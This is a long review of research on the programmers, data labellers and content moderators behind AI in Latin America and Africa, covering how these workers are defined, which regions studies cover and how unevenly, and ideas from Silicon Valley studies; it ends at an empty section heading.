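# Tech and data workers behind AI in Latin America and Africa: what research covers and what it misses

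## Who counts as a tech worker, a data worker and the Global South

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, image generators and recommendation feeds depend on paid human work, from gathering data to moderating what users post. Some of that work is programming. Much of the rest is labelling pictures, grading a chatbot's answers or deciding whether a video breaks a platform's rules, and companies in the United States and Europe often pay people in Latin America, Africa and Asia to do it. Researchers, unions and employers use different terms for these workers. The same person in Nairobi can be called a tech worker in one study, a data worker in another and a call-centre agent in her employer's files. Any claim about how much research exists on "tech workers in Africa" or "AI labour in the Global South" therefore depends on what those terms include.

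### From raw text to a moderated chatbot

Building a chatbot like ChatGPT starts with an enormous amount of text. The developer's engineers write programs that copy text from the public web, and the company licenses more from publishers. Most of the people who wrote that text have no contract with the developer. When the web lacks material the developer needs, such as recordings of a regional accent or worked answers to specialist questions, the company pays people to produce it, usually through an intermediary.

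AI software also learns from labels, which are tags that people attach to pieces of data (such as "this passage describes violence"). Some of the labelling for ChatGPT took place in Kenya. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Time* magazine investigation into Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. Its Kenyan employees earned less than two dollars an hour for reviewing and classifying disturbing material. Labellers generally either hold a short contract with an outsourcing company or are self-employed and find work through a website. Of the 63 data workers who told Pidoux and colleagues how long their contracts ran, 22 had contracts of six to twelve months, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had no contract. The sample is small and mostly made up of people who had already left the work, so it is more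 useful as an illustration of these arrangements than as a measure of how common they are.

Researchers and machine-learning engineers, who typically hold salaried jobs at the developer, do the training itself. They run a computation that adjusts the model's billions of numbers until it predicts text well. Data workers return at a later stage to write example answers or pick the better of two answers, and the engineers then train the chatbot to produce more of what these workers preferred.

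Testing again involves both groups. Engineers run automatic tests with known correct answers, raters score the open-ended replies that those tests can't cover, and outside specialists hired for short periods try to get the chatbot to give dangerous replies. Ordinary quality-assurance testers may work for a vendor. In the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Organizing Big Tech* (2021), labour organiser Emma Kinema says she organises them as well as software engineers.

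Deployment means putting the finished model into a product, and much of it happens outside the AI company. *Navigating the Sociotechnical Imaginaries of Brazilian Tech Workers* (Seto, 2025) quotes an employee of Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, which had built an internal interface to OpenAI's service under a special contract. Banks, retailers, oil companies and the consultancies that serve them employ the programmers who do this work.

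Moderation is the last step of production and starts once people use the product and post what they make with it. Content moderators review material that users or automatic filters flag and decide whether it stays up. Pidoux and colleagues point out that these decisions also form structured datasets, which companies use to train the next generation of automatic filters. Moderators are therefore in effect data labellers who work under time pressure.

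The type of contract does not cleanly separate programmers from other workers. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes US tech companies that move both computing and service roles to outside vendors, which hire temporary contractors on lower wages and with fewer benefits.

### The dispute over "tech worker"

Seto traces the idea of a tech worker to the information-systems field of the 1950s, where it meant professionals who design and manage information structures. Niebler (2025) writes in *What is a tech worker, really* that the term mostly refers to white-collar staff at firms like Google or Amazon. More recently, union drives among highly paid IT workers made the term popular and gradually broadened its meaning.

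The term "tech worker" has no agreed scope. A definition by sector counts everyone a tech company employs, while a definition by occupation counts people in any industry who do knowledge-intensive work related to coding.

In DigiLabour's 2022 interview *Organizing Tech Workers and Recoding Power*, the political scientist Sidney Rothstein, who studied organising at four tech companies in the United States and Germany, defends defining tech workers by sector. He concedes that defining them by either occupation or sector produces odd results. The occupation definition includes a programmer for a lumber yard and perhaps the IT administrator at a dental office, while the sector definition includes Facebook's security guards and bus drivers. He chooses the sector definition because he wants the label to help people organise. The tech industry's history and imagery, such as hoodies and two guys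 in a garage, can give its workers a common point of reference, even where they don't match the workers' lives. People in the same firm also often work near each other, which makes it easier to build a union. Meredith Whittaker, a researcher and former Google worker, makes the same choice in the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's report, where she asks for definitions that "map to the solidarities necessary to build the power" to contest these companies.

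Seto places the media theorist Christian Fuchs in the same camp, though Fuchs's own category is "digital labour" and includes many people who don't work for tech companies. Fuchs (2013), in *Theorising and analysing digital labour*, starts by asking where computers and phones come from and who produced them. His answer includes people who dig minerals in African mines under slave-like conditions, assembly workers at Foxconn in China, software engineers in India and at Google, call-centre staff, and even the users of online services. Fuchs and Sandoval (2014), in *Digital Workers of the World Unite!*, develop this into a typology of all the labour needed to produce, circulate and use digital media. They reason that the whole chain produces a device or a website, so a definition that starts with programmers leaves out people whose work programming depends on.

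A broad definition of digital labour is hard to limit. Winn, in *Digital labour, academic labour and Karl Marx*, observes that a miner may go a month without touching any information technology, and that if mining is digital labour, then industrial food production, which also relies on computers, probably is too. A category this broad is useful for showing the work that goes into making a phone, but much less useful for finding out what the workers it covers have in common.

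The sociologist Robert Dorschel favours the narrow definition for roughly this reason. In Seto's summary of his argument, tech workers generally have advanced education, specialised knowledge, relative autonomy and better conditions than most of the working class, and analysing them together with hardware assemblers and microtask workers will lead to mistakes. Dorschel (2022), in *Tech Workers und das achtsam-moralische Selbst*, describes them as highly paid knowledge workers in a range of related occupations that includes user experience (UX) designers, programmers and data scientists. He objects just as much to grouping them with the founders and venture capitalists above them. He also thinks that research on digital labour has studied work *on* platforms, such as food delivery, at the expense of the work *behind* them. The people who do the work behind platforms have what he calls inscription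 power, because they write the software and their values may end up in it.

It is unclear how much power that is. In *The Social Codes and Class Identity of Tech Workers*, an LSE Review of Books piece on Dorschel's 2025 book, Akhavi doubts that it is much, because an employer can easily detect and punish a programmer who writes something the owners don't want. Dorschel's sample was also narrower than even the narrow definition because, as Akhavi notes, it included data scientists and UX designers but left out developers, the largest group in software work.

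The same thing happens, more severely, with the wide definition, which does not by itself bring workers at the bottom of the industry into a study. Sum and colleagues combine both tests, counting technical staff anywhere and all staff at tech companies, including contractors and gig workers. But the 44 worker-organisers they interviewed in the United States were mostly full-time employees of technology companies. Only a handful did platform or logistics work, and none came from the vendors who supply food, cleaning or transport. The researchers attribute this partly to recruitment, since their call was most likely to reach people who already thought of themselves as tech workers.

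Rothstein is mostly asking which word will help people act together, while Dorschel is mostly asking which word picks out a group with a shared position in society. Dorschel's question matters more for a review of research. If "tech worker" covered both engineers and labellers, a dozen studies of labellers in Nairobi would count as a dozen studies of African tech workers, which would hide the near-absence of research on African engineers. In this report, "tech worker" therefore means someone who designs or programs software, databases or AI systems, which is close to Seto's own definition. Seto admits that a strict definition can make it look as though the industry consists only of code. A good separate term for the other workers reduces that problem.

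### Data workers and the companies that hire them

A data worker is someone who is paid to produce, label, check or moderate the data and outputs that AI systems depend on. A content moderator is a data worker who decides whether material posted online breaks a platform's rules. Some researchers treat moderation as a fast, specialised form of labelling, while others stress that moderators constantly face situations the platform's guidelines don't cover. The jobs overlap in practice. Of the 81 people who answered Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire, 78 called themselves content moderators, and 18 of those also labelled data. The other three only labelled data.

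Most data workers work for AI companies through an intermediary, either a microtask platform or an outsourcing firm. A microtask platform is a website that splits data work into small paid tasks and gives them to people it treats as self-employed. Amazon Mechanical Turk is the best-known example. An outsourcing firm, also called a BPO (business process outsourcing) firm, employs staff to do another company's work, often from another country. Such firms ran call centres, payrolls and accounts long before they took on image labelling. Pidoux and colleagues identify the main difference as who manages the work, with people supervising it at an outsourcing firm and software doing so on a platform. Some companies fall between the two, such as Sigma AI and Toloka AI, which pass labelling to remote workers in Africa but have no office there.

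Pidoux and colleagues object that existing definitions of data work list tasks but include little about what a person must know to do them. A moderator, for example, needs to know the language, slang and politics of the place a post comes from. The same objection can be made to the definition above, but researchers can use that definition by asking people what they did last week, without first settling how skilled the work is.

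### Hard cases

Four people show where the definitions strain. The table gives the verdicts.

| Person | Tech worker by sector? | Tech worker by occupation? | Data worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan graduate who rates chatbot answers at an outsourcing firm | Only if the outsourcing firm counts as a tech company | No | Yes |
| Data scientist at a Brazilian state oil company | No | Yes | No |
| Argentine freelance programmer who writes training examples for an AI model | Unclear, as there is no employer | Yes by skill, no by task | Yes |
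| "Customer service representative" who labels data | Only if the outsourcing firm counts as a tech company | No | Yes, whatever the job title |

A degree can't be what separates tech workers from data workers in Nairobi, although education is one of the criteria Dorschel uses to distinguish tech workers. The five members of the African Content Moderators Union who co-wrote the study with Pidoux all hold degrees, in fields such as psychology and international relations. The two groups can still be distinguished by programming, autonomy and pay.

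She is also hard to classify under the sector definition, which depends on who her employer is. Outsourcing exists partly to make that unclear. When Pidoux and colleagues asked people which companies they had worked for, 48 named Sama, 15 named Facebook or its parent Meta, and some named both an outsourcing firm and a platform. If the outsourcing firm is the employer and is not a tech company, the sector definition excludes the people who moderate tech companies' own sites, even though it was chosen for its inclusiveness.

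Defining tech workers by sector also leaves out data scientists at oil companies. Seto interviewed data scientists at Petrobras because Brazil, he notes, concentrates its IT and AI investment in oil and gas, agribusiness and mining. A study that recruits only at internet companies will miss a large share of the people who build AI in Brazil, even though that approach works reasonably well in California.

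The Argentine programmer could count as a tech worker or a data worker, depending on whether one classifies the person or the job. Under Seto's wording, which is based on expertise, she is a tech worker. But she sells data, and on that job she is a data worker, probably on similar terms to other freelancers. It seems best to classify the job and accept that one person can hold both kinds in the same week. Surveys that record only a main occupation will list her as a programmer and omit her data work.

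Customer service representatives are even easier to miss. Union members told Pidoux and colleagues that outsourcing firms sometimes describe their business purely as call-centre services, and that people with this title may label data, moderate content and answer customers all in one job. Researchers who rely on contracts or company records cannot identify these workers, however they define data work. This is one reason nobody knows how many data workers there are in Africa. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on them.

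### What "Global South" means, and where it misleads

Much of the literature on these workers places them in the "Global South". The American activist Carl Oglesby used the phrase in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. It became more common in the 1980s, after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line on the map between rich and poor countries. The usual modern list, from the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Middle East (excluding Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (excluding Australia and New Zealand).

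Radiya-Dixit and Christin (*Same Stereotypes, Different Term*, 2025) interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners, working in countries that included Brazil, Ghana, India and the United States, about what they mean by "Global South". Some meant a set of regions, some meant low- and middle-income countries, and others meant places with a colonial past. A few saw it as a perspective rather than a place, so a poor neighbourhood in a rich country could belong to the South and a wealthy elite in a poor country to the North.

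The interviews revealed four limits of the term "Global South". First, it hides differences of power both between and within countries. A South African participant complained that China lays Africa's internet cables on its own terms while presenting itself as a fellow member of the South. A Black Brazilian said his life was closer to those of lower-caste Indians than to those of São Paulo's white elite. Second, the term serves as a polite word for backward in AI and regulation. An Ethiopian researcher described a panel where the moderator kept asking him about AI policy "in Africa", as if more than 50 countries shared a single policy. Third, the term is associated with technological illiteracy. A Brazilian participant recalled that when police facial recognition led to unlawful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, the media blamed Brazilians for using the tool badly rather than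 the tool or the decision to use it. Fourth, the term suggests that technology flows one way, from rich countries that invent it to poor ones that buy it. An Indian researcher pointed out that rich countries rely on minerals and cheap labour from poor ones to invent it.

The first and last objections are both directly relevant to AI labour. The first is relevant because not all the companies that hire data workers are based in the North. Six of the 17 outsourcing firms that Pidoux and colleagues mapped have their headquarters in Africa.

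Radiya-Dixit and Christin found that 18 of the 20 participants used the term in their online writing anyway, and only two of those 18 used it in an openly critical way. This is weak evidence of how common the term is in the field, because the researchers recruited people partly by searching for "Global South" and similar keywords. One Latin American researcher explained that she has to present her work as a contribution to knowledge of the Global South to get it published, while American colleagues never have to explain that theirs is about America. Others gave funders as a reason for using the term. "Majority World", the main alternative, also tends to lump countries together, and the South African participant said it had not caught on where she works. Radiya-Dixit and Christin advise writers to name the region or community they mean.

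Latin America here means Mexico, Central and South America and the Spanish-speaking Caribbean. Africa means the whole continent, including North Africa, which Pidoux and colleagues count as 55 countries. The evidence usually covers only part of each region. Of the 66 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they lived, 62 were in Kenya, two in Uganda and two in Ethiopia. Their answers describe work at a few Kenyan sites, and it is unclear how far they apply to Senegal or Egypt.

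## Which workers and regions the research covers

Seto and other researchers describe tech workers in Latin America and Africa as under-studied. The term can mean at least four things, and a region can be under-studied in one sense but fairly well studied in another.

In the simplest sense, a region is under-researched when few studies of it exist, so nobody can check one finding against another. The number of studies per worker also matters, because a region with few programmers would have few studies even if researchers spread their attention evenly. The number of countries covered matters too, since fifty studies of Nairobi would raise Africa's total but reveal little about Dakar. And if the researchers all live elsewhere, outsiders choose the questions, however many studies there are.

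### Counts of studies by region

The largest recent count of where study participants come from covers research on responsible AI, meaning work on goals such as making AI systems fair, safe and transparent. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that interviewed, surveyed or observed people who work on AI in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in computer science and general databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Of these studies, 130 included participants from the United States, 62 from the UK or the rest of Europe, and nine from Asia.

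Deng and colleagues give no figure for Africa or Latin America. The number may not be zero, since they also give no figure for Australia but discuss several studies of Australian practitioners. Because 130 studies included Americans, at most 31 could have taken place entirely in Africa or Latin America. The real number is probably much smaller, because those 31 also include any studies done only in Germany, Finland or Australia.

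One passage in the review appears to contradict these figures. It gives the share of studies that recruited participants from the United States as 38.42%, and from the UK as 14.21%, but 130 out of 161 is 81%. The two percentages correspond to 73 and 27 out of 190, which match, to within rounding, the numbers of papers with American and British authors. The passage therefore probably describes where the authors work, and the count of 130 can stand.

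A bigger limitation is that Deng and colleagues excluded studies that covered only crowdworkers, public-sector developers or academic researchers. Their review mostly presents data workers as practitioners describe them, for example as annotators who lack the training to spot fairness problems and have few ways to object to biased guidelines. A region where most AI work is labelling would therefore have few studies in this count even if researchers had studied it thoroughly.

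*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviewed all 416 papers published from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Of these, 128 involved human participants from an identifiable country. In 84% of those 128 papers, every participant came from a Western country, and in 63% every participant came from the United States. The definition of "Western" follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington and excludes countries such as Argentina and Chile, so at most 20 of the 128 papers included anyone from Latin America or Africa.

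Most of these participants are not AI workers. In 90 of the 128 papers, the researchers used only ready-made datasets, such as American income records or German credit files, so a "participant" is usually a record in a dataset. Colombia has the second-highest number of participants of any country, 472,000, but they come from four papers at most. The study is good evidence of whose data researchers test algorithms on, but only indirect evidence of which AI workers they talk to. Papers whose authors ran their own interviews or surveys relied slightly less on Western participants, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

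The claim that outsourcing research ignores Africa also needs qualifying. *Evaluation Bias and Epistemic Inequality in Global Software Development* (Khosravi and Payberah, 2026) reports that a review of 91 outsourcing papers found no Africa-based studies. That review, *A Systematic Literature Review on IT Outsourcing Decision and Future Research Directions* (Hanafizadeh and Zareravasan, 2020), labels each paper by country in its appendix. The labels include no African country and only one Latin American study, from Brazil, compared with 20 from the United States and 11 from Germany. However, another 11 papers are labeled "multi-national" and could include African firms.

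Hanafizadeh and Zareravasan reviewed research on why client companies decide to outsource, and they deliberately left out the vendor's side. An engineer in Kigali who writes software for a Dutch bank works for the vendor, so she would be missing from this literature even if it covered Africa perfectly. Their review therefore shows which companies management scholars study, but it is weak evidence about outsourced workers. Some African research on client companies does exist. *Information Technology Outsourcing*, which covers 2010 to 2023, draws on interviews with executives at South Africa's five largest banks, and it too describes the available literature as "extremely limited".

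Seto's 2025 literature review is closest to the subject because it concerns tech workers and what they think technology is for. It isn't a systematic count, and it gives no search terms. Seto writes that research began with Silicon Valley and then spread mainly to Asia. In his passage on Asia, he cites about ten works, all on China or on Indian tech workers, including Indians who had moved to the United States or Germany. He cites four works on Latin America, one about hackathons and Mexican programmers and three about women or LGBTQIA+ people in Brazilian tech. He names no study of African tech workers and concludes that research on Latin America is limited, with "even less in Africa".

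Khosravi and Payberah, by contrast, list South America, along with Asia and Eastern Europe, among the regions that research on global software development has covered well. Both accounts may be right, because software engineering researchers study how teams in different countries coordinate, while Seto is interested in values and politics. Both fields cover Africa poorly, but Brazilian programmers could be familiar in software engineering research and nearly absent from research on values and politics.

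### Studies per developer

Dividing a region's share of studies by its share of the world's developers shows whether it has few studies for its size. A result above 1 means the region gets more attention than its size would predict, and a result below 1 means it gets less. Septiandri and colleagues use a similar ratio, with population in place of developers.

Developer counts by continent are hard to find, but Boston Consulting Group's *Develop the Developers* provides one, based on 2024 data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Its figures add up to 140.6 million developers. The table combines them with the counts from Deng and colleagues. For South America and Africa, where Deng and colleagues give no count, the table shows the result a single study would give.

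| Region | Studies out of 161 | Share of studies | Developers (millions) | Share of developers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America (US studies only) | 130 | 80.7% | 24.0 | 17.1% | 4.7 |
| Europe | 62 | 38.5% | 27.5 | 19.6% | 2.0 |
| Asia | 9 | 5.6% | 73.9 | 52.6% | 0.11 |
| South America | 1 (hypothetical) | 0.6% | 8.3 | 5.9% | 0.11 |
| Africa | 1 (hypothetical) | 0.6% | 4.7 | 3.3% | 0.19 |

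Take Asia as the worked case. Nine studies out of 161 is 5.6%, and 5.6 divided by 52.6 is about 0.11. North America's ratio is about 45 times higher. (The shares of studies add up to more than 100%, since one study can include several regions, so a ratio of 1 isn't exactly even coverage. Comparisons between rows are unaffected.)

Measured by studies per developer, Asia may be the most under-studied region in research on responsible AI. A single study of African practitioners would put Africa ahead of Asia, and a single South American study would put South America level with Asia. To match Europe's ratio, Africa would need about 11 of the 161 studies and South America about 19. There is no sign that either has nearly that many, but a few research groups could produce the missing dozen or so studies in several years.

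Ratios based on one or two studies are also very unstable. In Septiandri and colleagues' data, Iceland has the highest ratio (94) with only one paper, while India has a ratio of 0.2 with eight papers.

Estimates of the number of developers depend on who counts as one. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*, from a company that makes programming tools, puts the number of professional developers at 19.6 million in 2024. SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) gives a total more than twice as large. SlashData, a market research firm, combines account numbers and official employment statistics with its own survey. It counts anyone involved in a software project in any role, including people who use no-code tools. Its later page, *Global Developer Population*, raises the total to 48.4 million. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports more than 180 million, but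 many people with a GitHub account don't write software for a living.

The ratio depends only on the shares, which differ less. SlashData puts North America at about 20% of the world's developers and South America at 7%. South Asia and Greater China together have 28%, excluding Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. With these numbers, the North American ratio falls to about 4 and the Asian one rises to 0.2 at most, so a twentyfold difference remains. SlashData's regional breakdown has no figure for Africa, so the African row depends on GitHub accounts alone.

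All of these sources count developers in general, but the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed are about people who work on AI. Africa's share of those people is probably smaller than its share of GitHub accounts, and counting only them would then raise Africa's ratio. However, the number of developers is rising quickly, so studies per developer will fall unless research grows as fast. In BCG's data, Africa had the highest growth rate of any continent between 2019 and 2024, at 21%, followed by South America at 19.8%. GitHub reports that in 2025 about 6.5 developers a minute joined from Africa and the Middle East and about 6 from Latin America, compared with 12 from Europe.

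Nobody can make the same calculation for Africa's data workers, since there is no known official count of them to divide by.

### Who the authors are

In Deng and colleagues' review, 73 of the 161 papers had an author at an American institution and about 27 had one at a British institution. Finland, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands followed with around a dozen each. The 128 FAccT papers had 519 authors, and those whose location Septiandri and colleagues could identify worked in just 20 countries. Three quarters of the papers came from authors in a single country.

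Where researchers work may explain much of where study participants come from. Septiandri and colleagues cite an earlier study of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, which found that 81% of papers studied people in the country where the authors' institution was. If researchers mostly study people nearby, a region with few researchers will have few studies. International teams may not solve the problem. Septiandri and colleagues tested whether papers with authors from more countries drew on participants from poorer or less educated places, and found no association at FAccT and only a weak one at CHI.

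African researchers have a small presence in the organisations that run these conferences. *What do we know about Computing Education in Africa?* (Sanusi and Deriba, 2024) cites a finding that about 1% of the members of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional body in computing, are in Africa. Of the eight conferences the paper reviews, seven had never been held in Africa, and the other had been held there once, in South Africa in 2016.

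Rafael Grohmann, a Brazilian scholar of digital labour, thinks it matters who asks the research questions, even if the answers are sound. In *Labor-atories of Digital Economies*, he objects that academics in North America and Western Europe treat Latin America as a place to collect data or apply imported theories. His best example is the "gig economy". When he began studying platforms in Brazil, he thought the concept fitted the country badly because short-term informal work had always been normal there. After talking to colleagues from China, India and South Africa, he decided that the exception was the few rich countries with welfare states where scholars had coined the term. Researchers who start from those countries' experience will ask what platforms did to stable jobs, a question that doesn't suit workers who have never had a stable job.

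However, a researcher's affiliation doesn't show where they learned to think about the problem. Grohmann has worked in Canada since 2023, so a count of affiliations would list him as Canadian. Sanusi and Deriba wrote their review of African research at a Finnish university. An affiliation does show where a researcher's salary comes from, which probably influences the choice of topic.

### Coverage within each region

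The best count of studies within Africa comes from a neighbouring field, computing education. Sanusi and Deriba searched ten leading outlets and found 68 such studies on Africa, published between 1993 and 2023. Of these, 45 were from South Africa, which has about 4% of the continent's people.

Part of this imbalance may arise because Sanusi and Deriba used only one search term, "Africa". Any paper that names its country as South Africa contains that word, while a paper about Ghana turns up only if it also mentions the continent. Most papers probably do, so the search term seems unlikely to account for a two-thirds share. Sanusi and Deriba also left out studies that combined African participants with people from elsewhere, such as one with samples from Ghana and the United States. The participants were students and teachers, mostly at universities, so the count doesn't measure research on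 tech workers, though many of the participants may later become tech workers.

For software engineers, the only account of what research covers is a judgement by Khosravi and Payberah. They write that the limited research on Africa largely examines South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and North Africa, and that studies of Rwanda and Uganda are scarce. They support the first claim with four references. Two are papers by the same author on Mauritius and South Africa, one is about software security in developing countries, and one is an article on a software company's website. They may well be right, but four references can't establish how research is distributed across more than 50 countries. Their study compares engineers in Rwanda and Uganda with engineers in Sweden and the Netherlands, which fills some of the gap they describe.

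In Latin America, the works Seto cites cover Mexico and Brazil. His review includes neither Argentina nor Colombia, which SlashData names alongside Brazil as emerging hubs for technology outsourcing. Brazil's lead is less striking than South Africa's because Brazil is by far the largest country in its region and would have the most studies even if coverage were proportional to size. Size is a weaker explanation for the absence of Argentina and Colombia.

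Coverage within countries is uneven too. Khosravi and Payberah recruited through professional networks, so their Rwandan participants came disproportionately from consultancies in the capital, and they recommend that later studies go beyond capital cities. Only nine of the 68 education papers stated whether the setting was urban or rural. Grohmann, by contrast, studied Brazilian "click farms", platforms that pay people to produce fake followers and engagement. These platforms recruit in small and medium-sized cities, so a study that sampled only São Paulo would miss many of their workers.

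### Work in Spanish, Portuguese and French

English-speaking reviewers may have missed some existing research. Hanafizadeh and Zareravasan accepted only journal articles with full text in English, and excluded theses, book chapters and conference papers. Sanusi and Deriba also accepted only publications in English. Deng and colleagues searched with English keywords such as "fairness" and "red teaming", which a paper in Spanish might contain only in its abstract, if at all.

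Grohmann gives examples of work that failed to reach an international audience. In the 1970s, the Brazilian philosopher Álvaro Vieira Pinto wrote a book of more than 700 pages on the concept of technology. Nobody has translated it into English, and it remains largely unknown outside Brazil. Translation doesn't always help. The media theorist Jesús Martín-Barbero built a theory around "mediations", but the English edition of his book swapped the title and subtitle, so the word no longer appears in the main title. Grohmann also names about 20 researchers who now study technology from Latin American perspectives.

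These examples show that English-speaking academics overlook Latin American thought, but not that a large body of research on Latin American programmers goes unread in Portuguese or Spanish, because the work he describes is mostly about theories of technology, platform labour and informal selling. Seto, who did his fieldwork in Brazil and should be well placed to find Portuguese-language studies, cites only three works on Brazilian tech workers besides his own. This may mean that few exist, although a short handbook chapter leaves little room to cite more.

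Language could hide a good deal of work from French- and Portuguese-speaking African countries such as Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and Mozambique, but it can't explain the imbalance among English-speaking ones. South Africa dominates the education count even though Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda also have universities that teach and publish in English. Rwanda and Uganda, where Khosravi and Payberah found so little, both have English as an official language.

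The objection is stronger for Latin America, where nearly all local scholars can publish in Spanish or Portuguese. Nobody seems to have measured how much relevant work the English-language databases miss. A simple test would be to repeat Deng and colleagues' search in both languages, including regional databases and theses. If that search found 30 studies of developers, most of the claim about Latin America would be wrong.

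### The many studies of Kenyan data workers

Another objection is that "under-studied" is an odd word for some African AI workers. Academics, journalists and campaigners have repeatedly interviewed moderators and labellers in Nairobi, and some data workers now complain about being researched.

The general claim that researchers have ignored African AI workers is probably wrong about Kenyan content moderators. There seems to be no published count of the relevant studies, so this judgment rests on a plausible impression of how many exist.

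The objection doesn't address the gap in research on African software engineers. Accepting it also makes the imbalance between countries worse, since almost everyone who told Pidoux and colleagues where they lived was in Kenya. More studies of Nairobi would increase the number of studies on Africa but not the number of countries covered.

These studies may also overlap in the people they cover. More than half of Pidoux and colleagues' respondents, for example, had worked for Sama. If other researchers recruit through the same union and the same former employees, several papers may describe largely the same few hundred people, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it looks.

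### The least covered countries and occupations

Khosravi and Payberah single out two African countries, Rwanda and Uganda, as neglected, but there is now at least one study of engineers there. Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Angola, Mozambique and Ethiopia, which has well over 100 million people, do not appear in their account of the literature or in those by Seto and by Hanafizadeh and Zareravasan. In Latin America, Argentina, Colombia, Peru, Bolivia, Paraguay and all of Central America are also absent from all three. Studies of these places may exist, particularly in languages other than English, but these three sets of researchers, who surveyed related literatures, did not report any.

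Even in well-covered countries, research covers some occupations less than others. Deng and colleagues found that research on responsible AI concentrates on machine-learning engineers, responsible-AI specialists and user-experience researchers. Product managers, lawyers, compliance staff and the procurement officers who decide which AI system to buy get much less attention. Procurement officers may matter more in countries that import most of their AI, because local staff have the most say over a system someone else designed when they are buying it.

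Developers in government are missing because Deng and colleagues excluded studies that covered only them. Hanafizadeh and Zareravasan likewise left staff at outsourcing vendors out of their review. They note that even on the client side, researchers have mostly taken the chief information officer's viewpoint, and they recommend studying the people whose careers outsourcing affects or threatens.

In every region, the newest kinds of AI work are the least studied. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies up to August 2025, and most dealt with older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. They say it is unclear how far the findings apply to people who build generative AI, and they call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A programmer in Lagos or Bogotá who adapts one of those companies' models for a local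 bank does a different job from either group, and the American studies of loan-scoring teams may be a poor guide to it.

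## What studies of Silicon Valley, India and China say about tech workers

Little local research exists on programmers in Bogotá or Lagos, so anyone writing about them will probably start from ideas developed elsewhere. The most influential of these concerns Silicon Valley and is more than thirty years old.

### The Californian ideology

In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), Barbrook and Cameron argued that so many people in American computing combined hippie tastes with right-wing economics because they shared a belief that technology would set people free by itself, as long as governments kept out of the way. Believers on the left expected an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without censorship, while those on the right expected an electronic marketplace where anyone could become an entrepreneur. Many people held both hopes without having to choose between them.

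Barbrook and Cameron thought this outlook suited the working lives of the "virtual class", a term they took from other writers for engineers, computer scientists, game developers and similar specialists. Companies could not replace these workers with machines or put them on an assembly line. The workers were well paid and could decide when and where to work, but they were hired on fixed-term contracts with no promise of renewal. They depended on the market and disliked authority, so a pro-market, anti-state philosophy appealed to them. To accept it, they had to overlook that American taxpayers had paid for most of the early internet and that defence contracts had built up much of California's technology industry.

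The historian Fred Turner traced the same outlook to the counterculture of the 1960s. According to Seto's summary, Turner describes how entrepreneurship and meritocratic competition replaced the counterculture's tradition of collective organising in the 1980s. Barbrook and Cameron put more weight on the defeat of the radical movements, arguing that police repression and commercial success broke them and that people who had once wanted to change society settled for personal freedom at work.

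The essay describes what prominent writers told tech workers to think, so it is weak evidence of what most of them believed. In an interview in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), Barbrook said that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's course in London to do research in the Bay Area. They relied on books, magazines such as *Wired* and online material, and wrote partly to explain how their course would differ from the Californian approach.

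Later interviews with American organisers by Sum and colleagues offer some support. One organiser said the industry's individualism leads people to treat a layoff as a personal failure and work harder instead of questioning the cause. But this is the organiser's explanation of why coworkers didn't join, and the coworkers might have given a different one.

### From entrepreneurs to critics

For *A new middle-class fraction with a distinct subjectivity* (2022), Robert Dorschel interviewed 40 tech workers to test a common claim in sociology that middle-class employees now see themselves as small businesses and run their whole lives with the market in mind. He found that this ideal still attracted tech workers, but that four other attitudes had developed alongside it: criticism of economic inequality, concern for diversity, an ethic of mindfulness, and a lifestyle meant to look ordinary. He calls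 the result a "post-neoliberal subjectivity", a sense of self that has partly moved away from the market-centred one. He also considers whether capitalism could absorb these attitudes. For example, a company can offer meditation classes and diversity training without raising its contractors' pay.

For his later book, *The Social Codes of Tech Workers*, Dorschel drew on more than 50 interviews in the United States and Germany. Akhavi calls the pattern Dorschel found "inactive activism", because the interviewees sincerely criticise society but seldom act on their criticism. Not all tech workers are critical. A writer who interviewed coders for Berliner Gazette's *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?* found that some cared mainly about what was technically possible and saw technology as a neutral tool, leaving society to decide how to use it.

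Other researchers have studied the minority who do act. JS Tan, Natalia Luka and Emily Mazo set out to explain why American tech workers increasingly organise, when few people expected them to join a labour movement, according to a notice from MIT's planning department (MIT DUSP, *JS Tan ILR Review Article*). Sum and colleagues report the study's main finding, that taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicts taking part in labour organising. This could mean that protesting about a military contract teaches people to organise over pay, or just that the same outspoken people do both. Tan is an organiser and has since written a history of the movement with Clarissa Redwine (excerpted in Tan and Redwine (2026), *The Beginnings of TWC*). Three of the four researchers in Sum's team had also been heavily involved in union campaigns. This gives them better access, but the literature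 probably covers committed activists better than typical programmers.

For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) and a colleague searched American newspapers for protest actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, and identified 153 from 11,859 articles. Anonymous leaks and mild internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of the actions, and lawsuits 16%. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status (28%), followed by diversity and identity (16%) and opposition to war or support for Palestinians (14%). These causes include Dorschel's themes of inequality and diversity, but also ordinary complaints about work. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, although Abdalla can't tell whether workers protested less or newspapers covered protests less.

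### The British survey and its 59%

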